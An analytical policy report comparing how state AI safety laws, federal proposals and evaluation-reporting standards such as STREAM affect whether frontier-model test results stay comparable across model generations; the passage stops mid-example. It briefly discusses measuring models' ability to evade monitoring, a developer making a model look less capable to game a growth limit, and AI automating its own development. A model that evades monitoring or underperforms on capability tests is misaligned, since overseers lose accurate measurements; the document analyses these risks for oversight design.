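Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It shares the main features of the California and New York laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the act accepts system cards and, like SB 53, encourages best practice without requiring it.

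The Illinois law's main addition is a compulsory yearly audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that large developers must hire an independent third party to check their compliance. According to a fact sheet from the technology supplier Carahsoft, the audit checks compliance with the developer's own framework. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the report.

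An auditor could determine whether the developer ran the tests that its framework promised, which outsiders cannot do. A yearly audit may also cover several models. For instance, an auditor reviewing OpenAI for 2026 would see the internal records for several flagship models, and would be well placed to notice if OpenAI had changed a test's questions or settings between models.

But the auditor has to check compliance, and a developer can comply with its framework without producing comparable results. If the developer commits to "appropriate biological evaluations", it can run different tests on each model. An audit could then confirm that the developer tested each model without showing which one was more dangerous.

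A common format could come from state guidance or from auditors. According to LegiScan's summary, SB 315 directs the emergency management agency to issue guidance in consultation with the attorney general, and this guidance could include a template for results. Guidance is usually weaker than a rule, though, because developers may be free to depart from it. Auditors might also settle on a common checklist to make their work easier and their conclusions more defensible.

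Illinois's transparency reporting and audit requirements both start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same date for the audits. At the 2026 pace, developers could release several more generations of models before then.

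The table compares the three laws on the four questions.

| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer run the same test again? | Only if its framework commits it to the test | As in California, but the framework must be detailed | No general duty; the auditor checks promises in the framework |
| Must it keep the test conditions fixed, or report them? | No | No, though the office might try to require reporting by rule | No, though state guidance could recommend it |
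| Is there a common format? | Not for test results | Not yet; the office can make rules | Not yet; guidance or audit practice could create one |
| Must it announce and explain a dropped test? | Only if this materially changes the framework | As in California; the disclosure statement might add a duty | No separate duty in the bill's summary; the audit may reveal the change |

Because the three laws have so much in common, a reporting format adopted in one state could spread to the others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they use the same core regulatory template. A developer that had to prepare a detailed table for New York would probably publish the same one for California and Illinois, since writing three different reports on one model would cost more and invite questions about discrepancies. A federal law that overrode state laws would end this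 spread.

### Flexible reporting and its critics

Critics of SB 53 focus on verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check whether developers keep their commitments, so enforcement would have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". After the Hugging Face incident, Vartanian called for rules on how companies test frontier models and for third-party assessments.

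Verification and comparability are separate problems, however. An auditor could confirm the scores of two models that were given different tests, and readers would still not know how the models differ. A developer could also run the same test on both models and report the results in the same format, but make a scoring error. Audits can help catch scoring errors, but comparable results require a rule about the tests or how developers report them.

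Defenders of SB 53 see its flexibility as an advantage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The record of saturated tests supports this argument. If California had written OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges into law in 2025, developers would still have to run them, even though the best models had mastered them by September 2026.

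The Act was also meant to be modest. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

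This aim makes comparability more important, because lawmakers who want to learn from successive reports need to know whether a score changed because of the model or the test. A law could let developers choose their tests but require them to list any they had dropped since the last model and explain why. Testing methods could still improve under such a rule, and OpenAI has already shown that a developer can follow it. The defenders' argument is therefore much stronger against requiring particular tests than against requiring developers to disclose which ones they dropped.

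A notice rule might lead developers to publish fewer results if every test they mentioned created a duty to explain its later removal, just as the penalty for breaching a framework discourages them from naming tests in it. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by also requiring each report to include a minimum level of detail, but that would move the law further from the light-touch approach its defenders prefer.

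The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took a position between the two sides in November 2026. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. They support SB 53's approach, first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), of letting companies design their own safety practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

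The Carnegie report's summary recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to the risk of AI fully automating its own development. It also treats the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks as an early choice with long-term effects. The level of detail affects whether results can be compared over time, because the 30-day duty to explain a framework change covers a dropped test only if the framework is specific enough that dropping the test changes it. The summary does not propose a common format for test results or a rule on retired tests.

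Newsom's administration went further eight days later. According to the Governor of California, it recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI that can design its own successor. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. State standards could include a common format and require companies to explain dropped tests, but independent testing alone would not make results comparable if each tester chose its own methods.

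## US federal proposals for common government tests

Under the EU Code and the state laws, developers choose most of their own tests, so results are comparable over time only if developers choose to keep them comparable. If one government body instead ran the same tests, in the same harness and with the same settings, on every new frontier model, officials could compare each model's results with those of its predecessors and competitors. One candidate for this job in the United States is CAISI, which already tests some models before release by agreement with their developers.

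By early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and several members of Congress had proposed federal rules on testing, but Congress had passed none of them. The debate has focused on who should test a model and who can stop its release, and much less on whether the next model must take the same tests.

### What a single tester would need

A common tester needs legal access to every model it compares. In an executive order signed at the start of June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a developer submits models A and C but withholds B, the tester can measure the difference between A and C but can't tell which release brought the change, or whether B was more dangerous than either. Developers also have the most reason to withhold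 models they expect to do badly.

The arrangement seems to have become less voluntary since then. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It also reports that a White House body, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Unless Congress puts these practices into law, a later administration could abandon either one, along with any series of results it had produced.

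The tester needs access to a version of the new model without safeguards, because refusals can change a score, as they did in OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. It also needs the older models for overlap runs when it replaces a test, so a law would have to require developers to keep those models available or give the tester a secure copy.

The number of tests looks manageable. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers. If each released a major model every two months, as OpenAI did in the second half of 2026, the tester would receive 30 models a year. At 30 days each, it would have two or three reviews under way at any time. Smaller models and reruns of older ones would add to the workload. Because running the tests is comparatively cheap, Khan expects the main constraints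 to be classified computing facilities and expert staff, whom companies can pay more.

Finally, the tester has to control its own methods. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of them with the companies whose models it will assess. A company could then press CAISI to drop a test that its latest model did badly on. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say over them. If the methods became binding requirements, CAISI would have to give public notice of any change, invite comments and state its reasons under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules. This would create a public record of every break in the series. But the process is slow, and OpenAI's models took only about six months to reach the top of ARC-AGI-3.

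### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

OpenAI also acknowledges that tests triggered by a deployment may not show governments how capabilities change over time. It therefore proposes periodic assessments by CAISI-certified organisations. The first priorities would include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Assessors would use methods developed by CAISI, so the assessments could form a useful series. However, OpenAI does not propose that successive assessments share any tests, or that assessors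 explain changes to the tests.

CAISI would also set thresholds for when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation. These thresholds could leave gaps in the series. As with the EU's safe reference models, small improvements could add up unnoticed unless CAISI compared each version with the last one it had evaluated.

The other gap comes from the deadline. If CAISI failed to finish an evaluation in time because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. The missing results would probably also cluster in periods of frequent releases, when officials would most want to know how fast capabilities were growing.

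### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's proposal. The framework relies at first on independent evaluators. Each large developer would have to start working regularly with at least one evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would have access to unredacted reports and the most capable models, and would publish its own review of the risks. A government agency could eventually supplement or replace these evaluators.

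Anthropic is more specific than OpenAI about comparisons between reports. Under its proposal, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and discuss material changes in capabilities since the previous one. They would also publish a system card for any model materially more capable than all the covered models they had already deployed, and describe how the new model changed the earlier risk assessment. The government would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, whichever company made them.

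All of these provisions require someone to judge how capable one model is relative to another. Anthropic proposes no common test for this, so a developer could still describe the change in capability in words, as it can under the EU Code.

One safeguard against bias could make comparison harder. Anthropic suggests that the government might rate evaluators and assign the highest-rated ones at random, to stop developers from choosing lenient ones. A developer could then get a new evaluator for each model. As with California's audits, the results would be hard to compare unless the evaluators shared at least some tests.

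Anthropic later circulated a draft bill based on the framework. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before Congress.

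### The bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) to give Congress empirical data for its oversight of AI. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026.

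Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would establish CAISI in statute, with a director to oversee evaluations. Khan estimates the implied funding at about $100 million a year. A statutory body is a better basis for a long series of evaluations than one an administration can reorganise on its own.

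But the draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). If Congress did this before federal tests were ready, the public could lose reports under laws such as California's SB 53, with no federal results to continue the record. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also notes that the draft applied only to developers with revenues above $50 million, whereas the state laws place some duties on frontier developers of any size.

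Obernolte and Trahan developed part of this draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would have required model cards and set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and risk assessment (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, it would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

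Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and then a discussion draft. Maloy is the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor.

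| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test | Main provision relevant to comparison over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal | CAISI, and assessors certified by it | Periodic assessments with CAISI's methods |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal, with a draft bill | Independent evaluators, possibly the government later | Report on changes at least every six months |
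| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, partly developed into the FRONTIER Act | Evaluations overseen by CAISI's director | Permanent basis for CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed by Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Federal regulator sets up the evaluation system |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
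| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Limits on the growth of capabilities |

The last three bills all create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and none overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, each verification organisation could use its own tests unless the regulator prescribed common ones. The MONITOR Act would at least prevent gaps, because companies would need approval to release an advanced model.

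The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a single tester. Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them, even internally, so the record could include capable models that a company never released. But Hashim and colleagues don't mention a requirement in any of the three bills to repeat old tests or publish scores.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. At OpenAI's pace in 2026, a developer could release about nine flagship models in that time. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its current term ends in early January 2027, they lapse and their sponsors would have to start again in the next Congress.

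### Limits on the growth of capabilities

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on the inputs to model development. Hashim and colleagues consider it the first bill to deal directly with pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers create AIs above a specified capability level.

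No one can apply such a limit unless the measure stays the same from one model to the next. A growth rate is the difference between two measurements divided by the time between them, and that difference can't be calculated if the test changes in between.

The measure also has to be precise. Suppose the limit is 3 points in six months on an index, and each model's score has a 95% margin of error of ±2 points. If the errors are independent, the margin for the difference between two scores is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. A measured rise of 4 points could then reflect a true rise of about 1 to 7 points, so CAISI could not prove that the company had exceeded the limit.

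In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't rely on a set of exam questions. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a short piece of text, and only later train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding text),

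where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L when the logarithm is natural. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

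Loss allows comparisons between models over a much longer period than most benchmarks do. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on the same text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If CAISI had limited OpenAI to the earlier rate, OpenAI would now reach the limit for a whole year in about seven weeks.

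Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic in December and published the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them: loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts; companies can shift the figure by changing the training set-up or the evaluation format; and a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic was also concerned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

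The OpenAI models that Kaplan used as examples illustrate the first drawback. The figures below come from oaoage, and the index, called AECI, measures general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Under a limit on loss, GPT-4.5 would count as the most advanced of the four, although it comes third on the index. There would also appear to be almost no growth between GPT-4o and o3, which are 22 points apart. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

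Comparing companies is harder still. Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the values. Comparing slopes would be enough to show that one company's progress had sped up. It would be a weak basis for a uniform legal limit, because a fall of 0.05 on one company's code may represent more progress than the same fall on another's.

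Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI accelerates AI research. He also plans for Anthropic to share data with OpenAI and others. For general capability, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* already combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. If CAISI used a general index for a growth limit, it would still need separate tests for biology and hacking, because a general index can hide a sharp rise in capability in one dangerous field.

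A limit would also reverse the usual incentive, since a developer would benefit from a model that looked less capable than it was. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z, so that a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss as one part of a wider system, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it.

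CAISI could instead limit inputs, such as the computing power a company uses to improve its models. This would also need common definitions. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that would still work if companies relabelled their research to avoid the limit. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Even a perfect count of computing power would miss improvements in how efficiently companies use it. For this reason, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity a much better basis than computing power.

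### Methods that do not yet exist

Khan objects that OpenAI's most important requirements, including comparable transparency reports, require methods and definitions that nobody has developed. Evaluators have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even a model's abilities in hacking and weapons. OpenAI does not define "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability depend on it. Khan expects the work to take years and cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials had still not settled what counts as a reportable incident under that law.

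OpenAI proposes phasing in the duties so that mandatory testing starts only when CAISI is ready. This makes it less likely that a bad test will become compulsory, but it delays the first comparable results, perhaps by several generations of models.

Measuring change requires less agreement than measuring danger. Experts may disagree about which score on a hacking test makes a model dangerous, but they can still see which of two models scored higher, and by how much, if both were given the same test under the same conditions. OpenAI's loss series is useful in this way even though nobody knows what level of loss would be unsafe. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared dataset for all frontier companies, which would remove one obstacle to comparing losses across companies.

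This answer works less well for recursive self-improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues argued in November that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). An unchanged test in this area could soon become saturated or miss the abilities that matter most. CAISI might therefore have to begin with hacking and biology, where many usable tests already exist, and develop tests for the other areas while the first series is running.

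Khan also says the government could set up transparency reports faster than any other part of the blueprint, because the laws and company reports already provide templates. But a common template would not make scores from different tests comparable.

### Who would see the results

Government testing could give officials comparable results while the public sees few of them. OpenAI wants CAISI to use classified computing facilities and data from national security agencies. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a biology test based on intelligence about real threats could help an attacker. But CAISI could often publish a score, the version of the test and the previous model's score without revealing the tasks.

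OpenAI's blueprint makes developers responsible for publishing findings. A company could accurately report what CAISI found about its new model but omit how much the model had changed from its predecessor, even if CAISI had measured the change. Developers could also redact their transparency reports, and Khan warns that the permitted grounds are broad enough to cover almost anything. Khan proposes that developers file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone rule on disputed redactions.

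Anthropic's framework sets a higher standard. Public information should let readers reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as they would if they knew everything the developer knows. The independent evaluator would also comment publicly on whether the redactions were appropriate.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how hard this standard is to meet. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended significantly on redacted evidence. If METR repeated the assessment six months later, it could compare the evidence from both assessments, but outside readers could compare little more than the conclusions.

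Companies can make some series public if they accept the commercial disadvantage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. OpenAI released its loss figures even though, as Pachocki acknowledged, they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Both companies published voluntarily, and either could stop or change its method before the next release.

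## Standard formats for reporting evaluations

Developers could describe their tests in a standard format, which would make their results easier to compare without new laws or a common tester. Researchers have proposed several such formats since 2025. STREAM is the most detailed and covers tests of chemical and biological abilities, while EvalCards and Evaluation Cards cover evaluations in general. These formats help readers find out how a developer ran a test, but none requires the developer to repeat it on its next model.

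### How STREAM works

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), published in August 2025, is the first version of a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The group that wrote it, which included staff of METR, SecureBio and GovAI, started from a checklist that one member had written for reports on weapons-related tests. Three members expanded the checklist independently and merged their drafts, and the group revised the result with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies. Five people also scored two real model reports with a near-final version, which helped the group find wording that readers interpreted differently.

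The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Number of criteria | What the report must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, the scores that would raise or reduce concern, and an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and computing limits |
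| Model performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did on the test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, if people graded the answers, the report doesn't need to describe an automated grader.

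For each criterion, a report scores 1 point if it meets all the requirements, 0.5 if it meets only the minimum requirement, and 0 otherwise. For the criterion on uncertainty, the minimum is a margin of error for the test result, and full credit also requires the number of times the evaluators ran the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies.

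Under STREAM, developers don't lose points for withholding information that would be dangerous to publish. They must state in the report that they gave the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party about those details. In an example question, a developer may simply black out the name of the pathogen. This is a sensible compromise for judging one model, but to compare results over time, readers would also need the independent party to confirm that the hidden test conditions were the same as last time, and STREAM does not require that.

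STREAM also assesses only the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a poor test if it describes the test well enough for readers to see its faults.

### What STREAM requires when a test or model changes

STREAM has no criterion for reporting the previous model's score or explaining why a test in the last report is missing from the new one. It applies to one document at a time, and information the developer has published elsewhere doesn't count. One of its sample answers describes a fictional developer that tested two earlier models alongside the new one, but only as an illustration of good practice.

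The criterion closest to a rule on changed tests applies when a developer uses a test that someone else designed. If the developer departs from the designer's recommended method or scoring, it must say so and briefly explain why. OpenAI did this for o3 in April 2025, when it made ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions open-ended to make the test harder. The criterion covers departures from the designer's version, not from the version the developer used for its last model, so it doesn't require a developer to report changes to its own in-house test between releases.

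The rule on the number of questions has a similar gap. OpenAI's virology test, for example, went from 350 questions to 322 between two cards. If OpenAI had selected the 322 from a larger test, STREAM would require it to give the size of the full test and explain the selection. If 322 was the size of a revised test, OpenAI would only have to state that number, and readers would have to find the older card to notice the change.

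The elicitation criteria are more useful for comparisons over time. For full credit, a report must describe in detail the prompts, tools and any limits on time or computation. It must also state which safeguards were active and, where relevant, how far refusals affected the result. A reader with two such reports could check whether the conditions matched, which is impossible with most published results.

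STREAM calls for a comparison between models in one situation, when a developer tested only an earlier snapshot of a model and not the version it released. For full credit, the developer must estimate how much the two versions differ in ability. McCaslin and colleagues suggest running both on a benchmark that is not saturated, though a brief description in words is also acceptable. The same method would work for comparing a new model with last year's, but the criterion covers only versions of the model being released.

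McCaslin and colleagues are cautious about using earlier models as a reference point because of a "ratcheting" effect, in which comparisons with ever more capable models hide how dangerous the newest one is in absolute terms. Human experts are a steadier reference point if the developer keeps using the same baseline. But a report could meet STREAM's criteria for human baselines without mentioning a switch like OpenAI's from the median expert to the top fifth.

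### Three model reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores show what the developers disclosed, not how well they followed the standard. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, so the rest of the industry probably disclosed less.

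For most tests, two of the three analysts scored the report separately, and then all three met to settle any differences, occasionally by majority vote. Only one analyst did the first assessment of the Gemini report. The companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final. All three analysts had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable readers could disagree with some of their ratings.

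Of the 23 criteria counted, eight were fully satisfied by at least one test in the reports, another eight were only ever partially satisfied, and seven were never satisfied, even partially. Individual tests did much worse than this combined result.

| Report and test | Criteria at least partially met |
|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3, long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
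| Claude Opus 4, questions from LAB-Bench (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, virology and weapons-related knowledge (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology results but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no margins of error. Each company could have improved its report by including both.

None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion about the model's abilities. The missing detail on elicitation does the most harm to comparisons over time, because readers cannot tell whether a later model scored higher under the same conditions. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have withheld such details to avoid helping attackers or competitors.

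The o3 report also shows how the choice of test version can hide progress. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI's report did not reveal this nine-point gain, possibly because the easier version was saturated at 59%, far below its nominal maximum. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released the report, so OpenAI could not have flagged the difference.

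Reed and colleagues recommended scoring later reports in the same way, and had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra supports that impression in one respect, because it gives biology scores with refusals counted in two ways. Demands on outside testers have also grown. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), OpenAI's 2026 playbook requires third-party assessments to disclose the system tested, its tools and harness, the elicitation methods and the checks on validity. These requirements overlap with the STREAM criterion on elicitation that all three developers had failed to meet in their own reports.

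*Benchmark Contamination* also proposes a useful way to fill in a form when the evaluator lacks an answer. If a model's score was still rising at the largest computing budget tried, the evaluator should say so, and readers can then treat the score as a minimum. If a later model scores higher with a larger budget, the earlier model might have scored at least as high with that budget.

### EvalCards

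A full STREAM report takes several pages for each group of tests. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter summary for general-purpose models. It reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and groups the problems under reproducibility (readers could not repeat the tests), accessibility (they could not easily find or understand the results) and accountability (they had no clear way to challenge the results).

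An EvalCard lists the input types, output types and languages that the developer tested, along with the results on abilities and safety. Each result has its own row showing the benchmark, the scoring measure and how the developer prompted the model. The card also has room for outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues want it to include the evaluations that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires for models with systemic risk, and want developers to provide a procedure for challenging the claims they make.

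Two cards may have little in common. The sample cards for the open models OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base list nine and eleven ability benchmarks respectively, but only IFEval, a test of following instructions, appears on both. OLMo scored 72.3 on it and Qwen scored 81.2. Even these two scores need further checking before anyone compares them, because the cards describe the scoring measure differently, as "Pass@1" and "strict prompt accuracy", and put the results in different prompting columns. In mathematics, OLMo scored 32.5 on MATH and Qwen scored 84.8 on MATH-500, a smaller set.

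The OLMo card has one safety result and the Qwen card has none. A blank row at least makes an omission obvious, whereas readers could more easily miss it in a long document with its own structure. Readers who had the previous model's card could also tell from a blank row that the developer had stopped testing for a risk.

### Evaluation Cards and the comparability signal

Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues introduced in June 2026, are a separate project, though Dhar contributed to both. The main difference is that software collects published results, so developers don't have to fill in a form. The software also matches different names for the same model or test and adds automatically generated descriptions of the benchmarks. The collection has more than 100,000 results from 635 benchmarks.

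Each score has a place in a hierarchy of benchmark family, individual benchmark, the part of the benchmark that the evaluator used, and scoring rule. This would keep MATH and MATH-500 scores separate. The software then computes four signals for readers: whether someone could repeat the test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the result, and whether different reports of the same result agree.

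The signal for agreement, which Reuel and colleagues call comparability, uses a simple formula. For one model, one test and one scoring rule, it divides the gap between the highest and lowest reported scores by the length of the scale:

spread = (highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible score − minimum possible score)

The software flags a result if the spread in its scores is greater than 0.05. It checks the spread across test settings separately from the spread across reporting organisations. For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%, a spread of 0.142, which is nearly three times the limit.

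Few results can be checked in this way, because only 181 groups of results had scores from more than one organisation for the same model, test and scoring rule. The software flagged 94 of these groups (52%). Reuel and colleagues also report that it flagged only 7.2% of the model-test pairs reported by several organisations. But there were about 900 such pairs, and the 181 groups can cover at most 181 of them. The other 700 or more apparently had no scores the software could compare, so the second figure is lower mostly because comparisons were missing.

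The 5% limit is also crude, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, because it ignores random variation and is the same for every test. When a model gets about half the questions right on a 100-question test, two runs can easily differ by more than 5 points by chance. The limit is too generous near the top of the scale, where scores of 94% and 98% would pass although the first means three times as many wrong answers. Errors in matching names can also cause false alarms. In a sample that Reuel and colleagues checked by hand, the software identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks.

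A more basic limitation for comparisons over time is that the signal compares reports about one model, rather than an old model with a new one. Readers can still use it to see how much a score may change for reasons other than the model. If different set-ups can shift GPT-5's score by 14 points, a 5-point gain for its successor means little unless both results come from the same set-up.

Evaluation Cards also have a field for recording whether a model or benchmark is still in use, has been withdrawn or has a newer replacement. Developers have to supply this information, and the field was empty for every benchmark in June 2026. Automation works well for collecting information that developers have already published, but it cannot supply unrecorded reasons.

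### Two complete forms for two different tests

Suppose a developer follows a common format perfectly for two successive models but gives them different biology tests. The forms might contain these invented entries.

| Field | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Protocol errors, version 1 | Experiment planning, version 1 |
| Questions | 200, all used | 120, all used |
| Safeguards | Off | Off |
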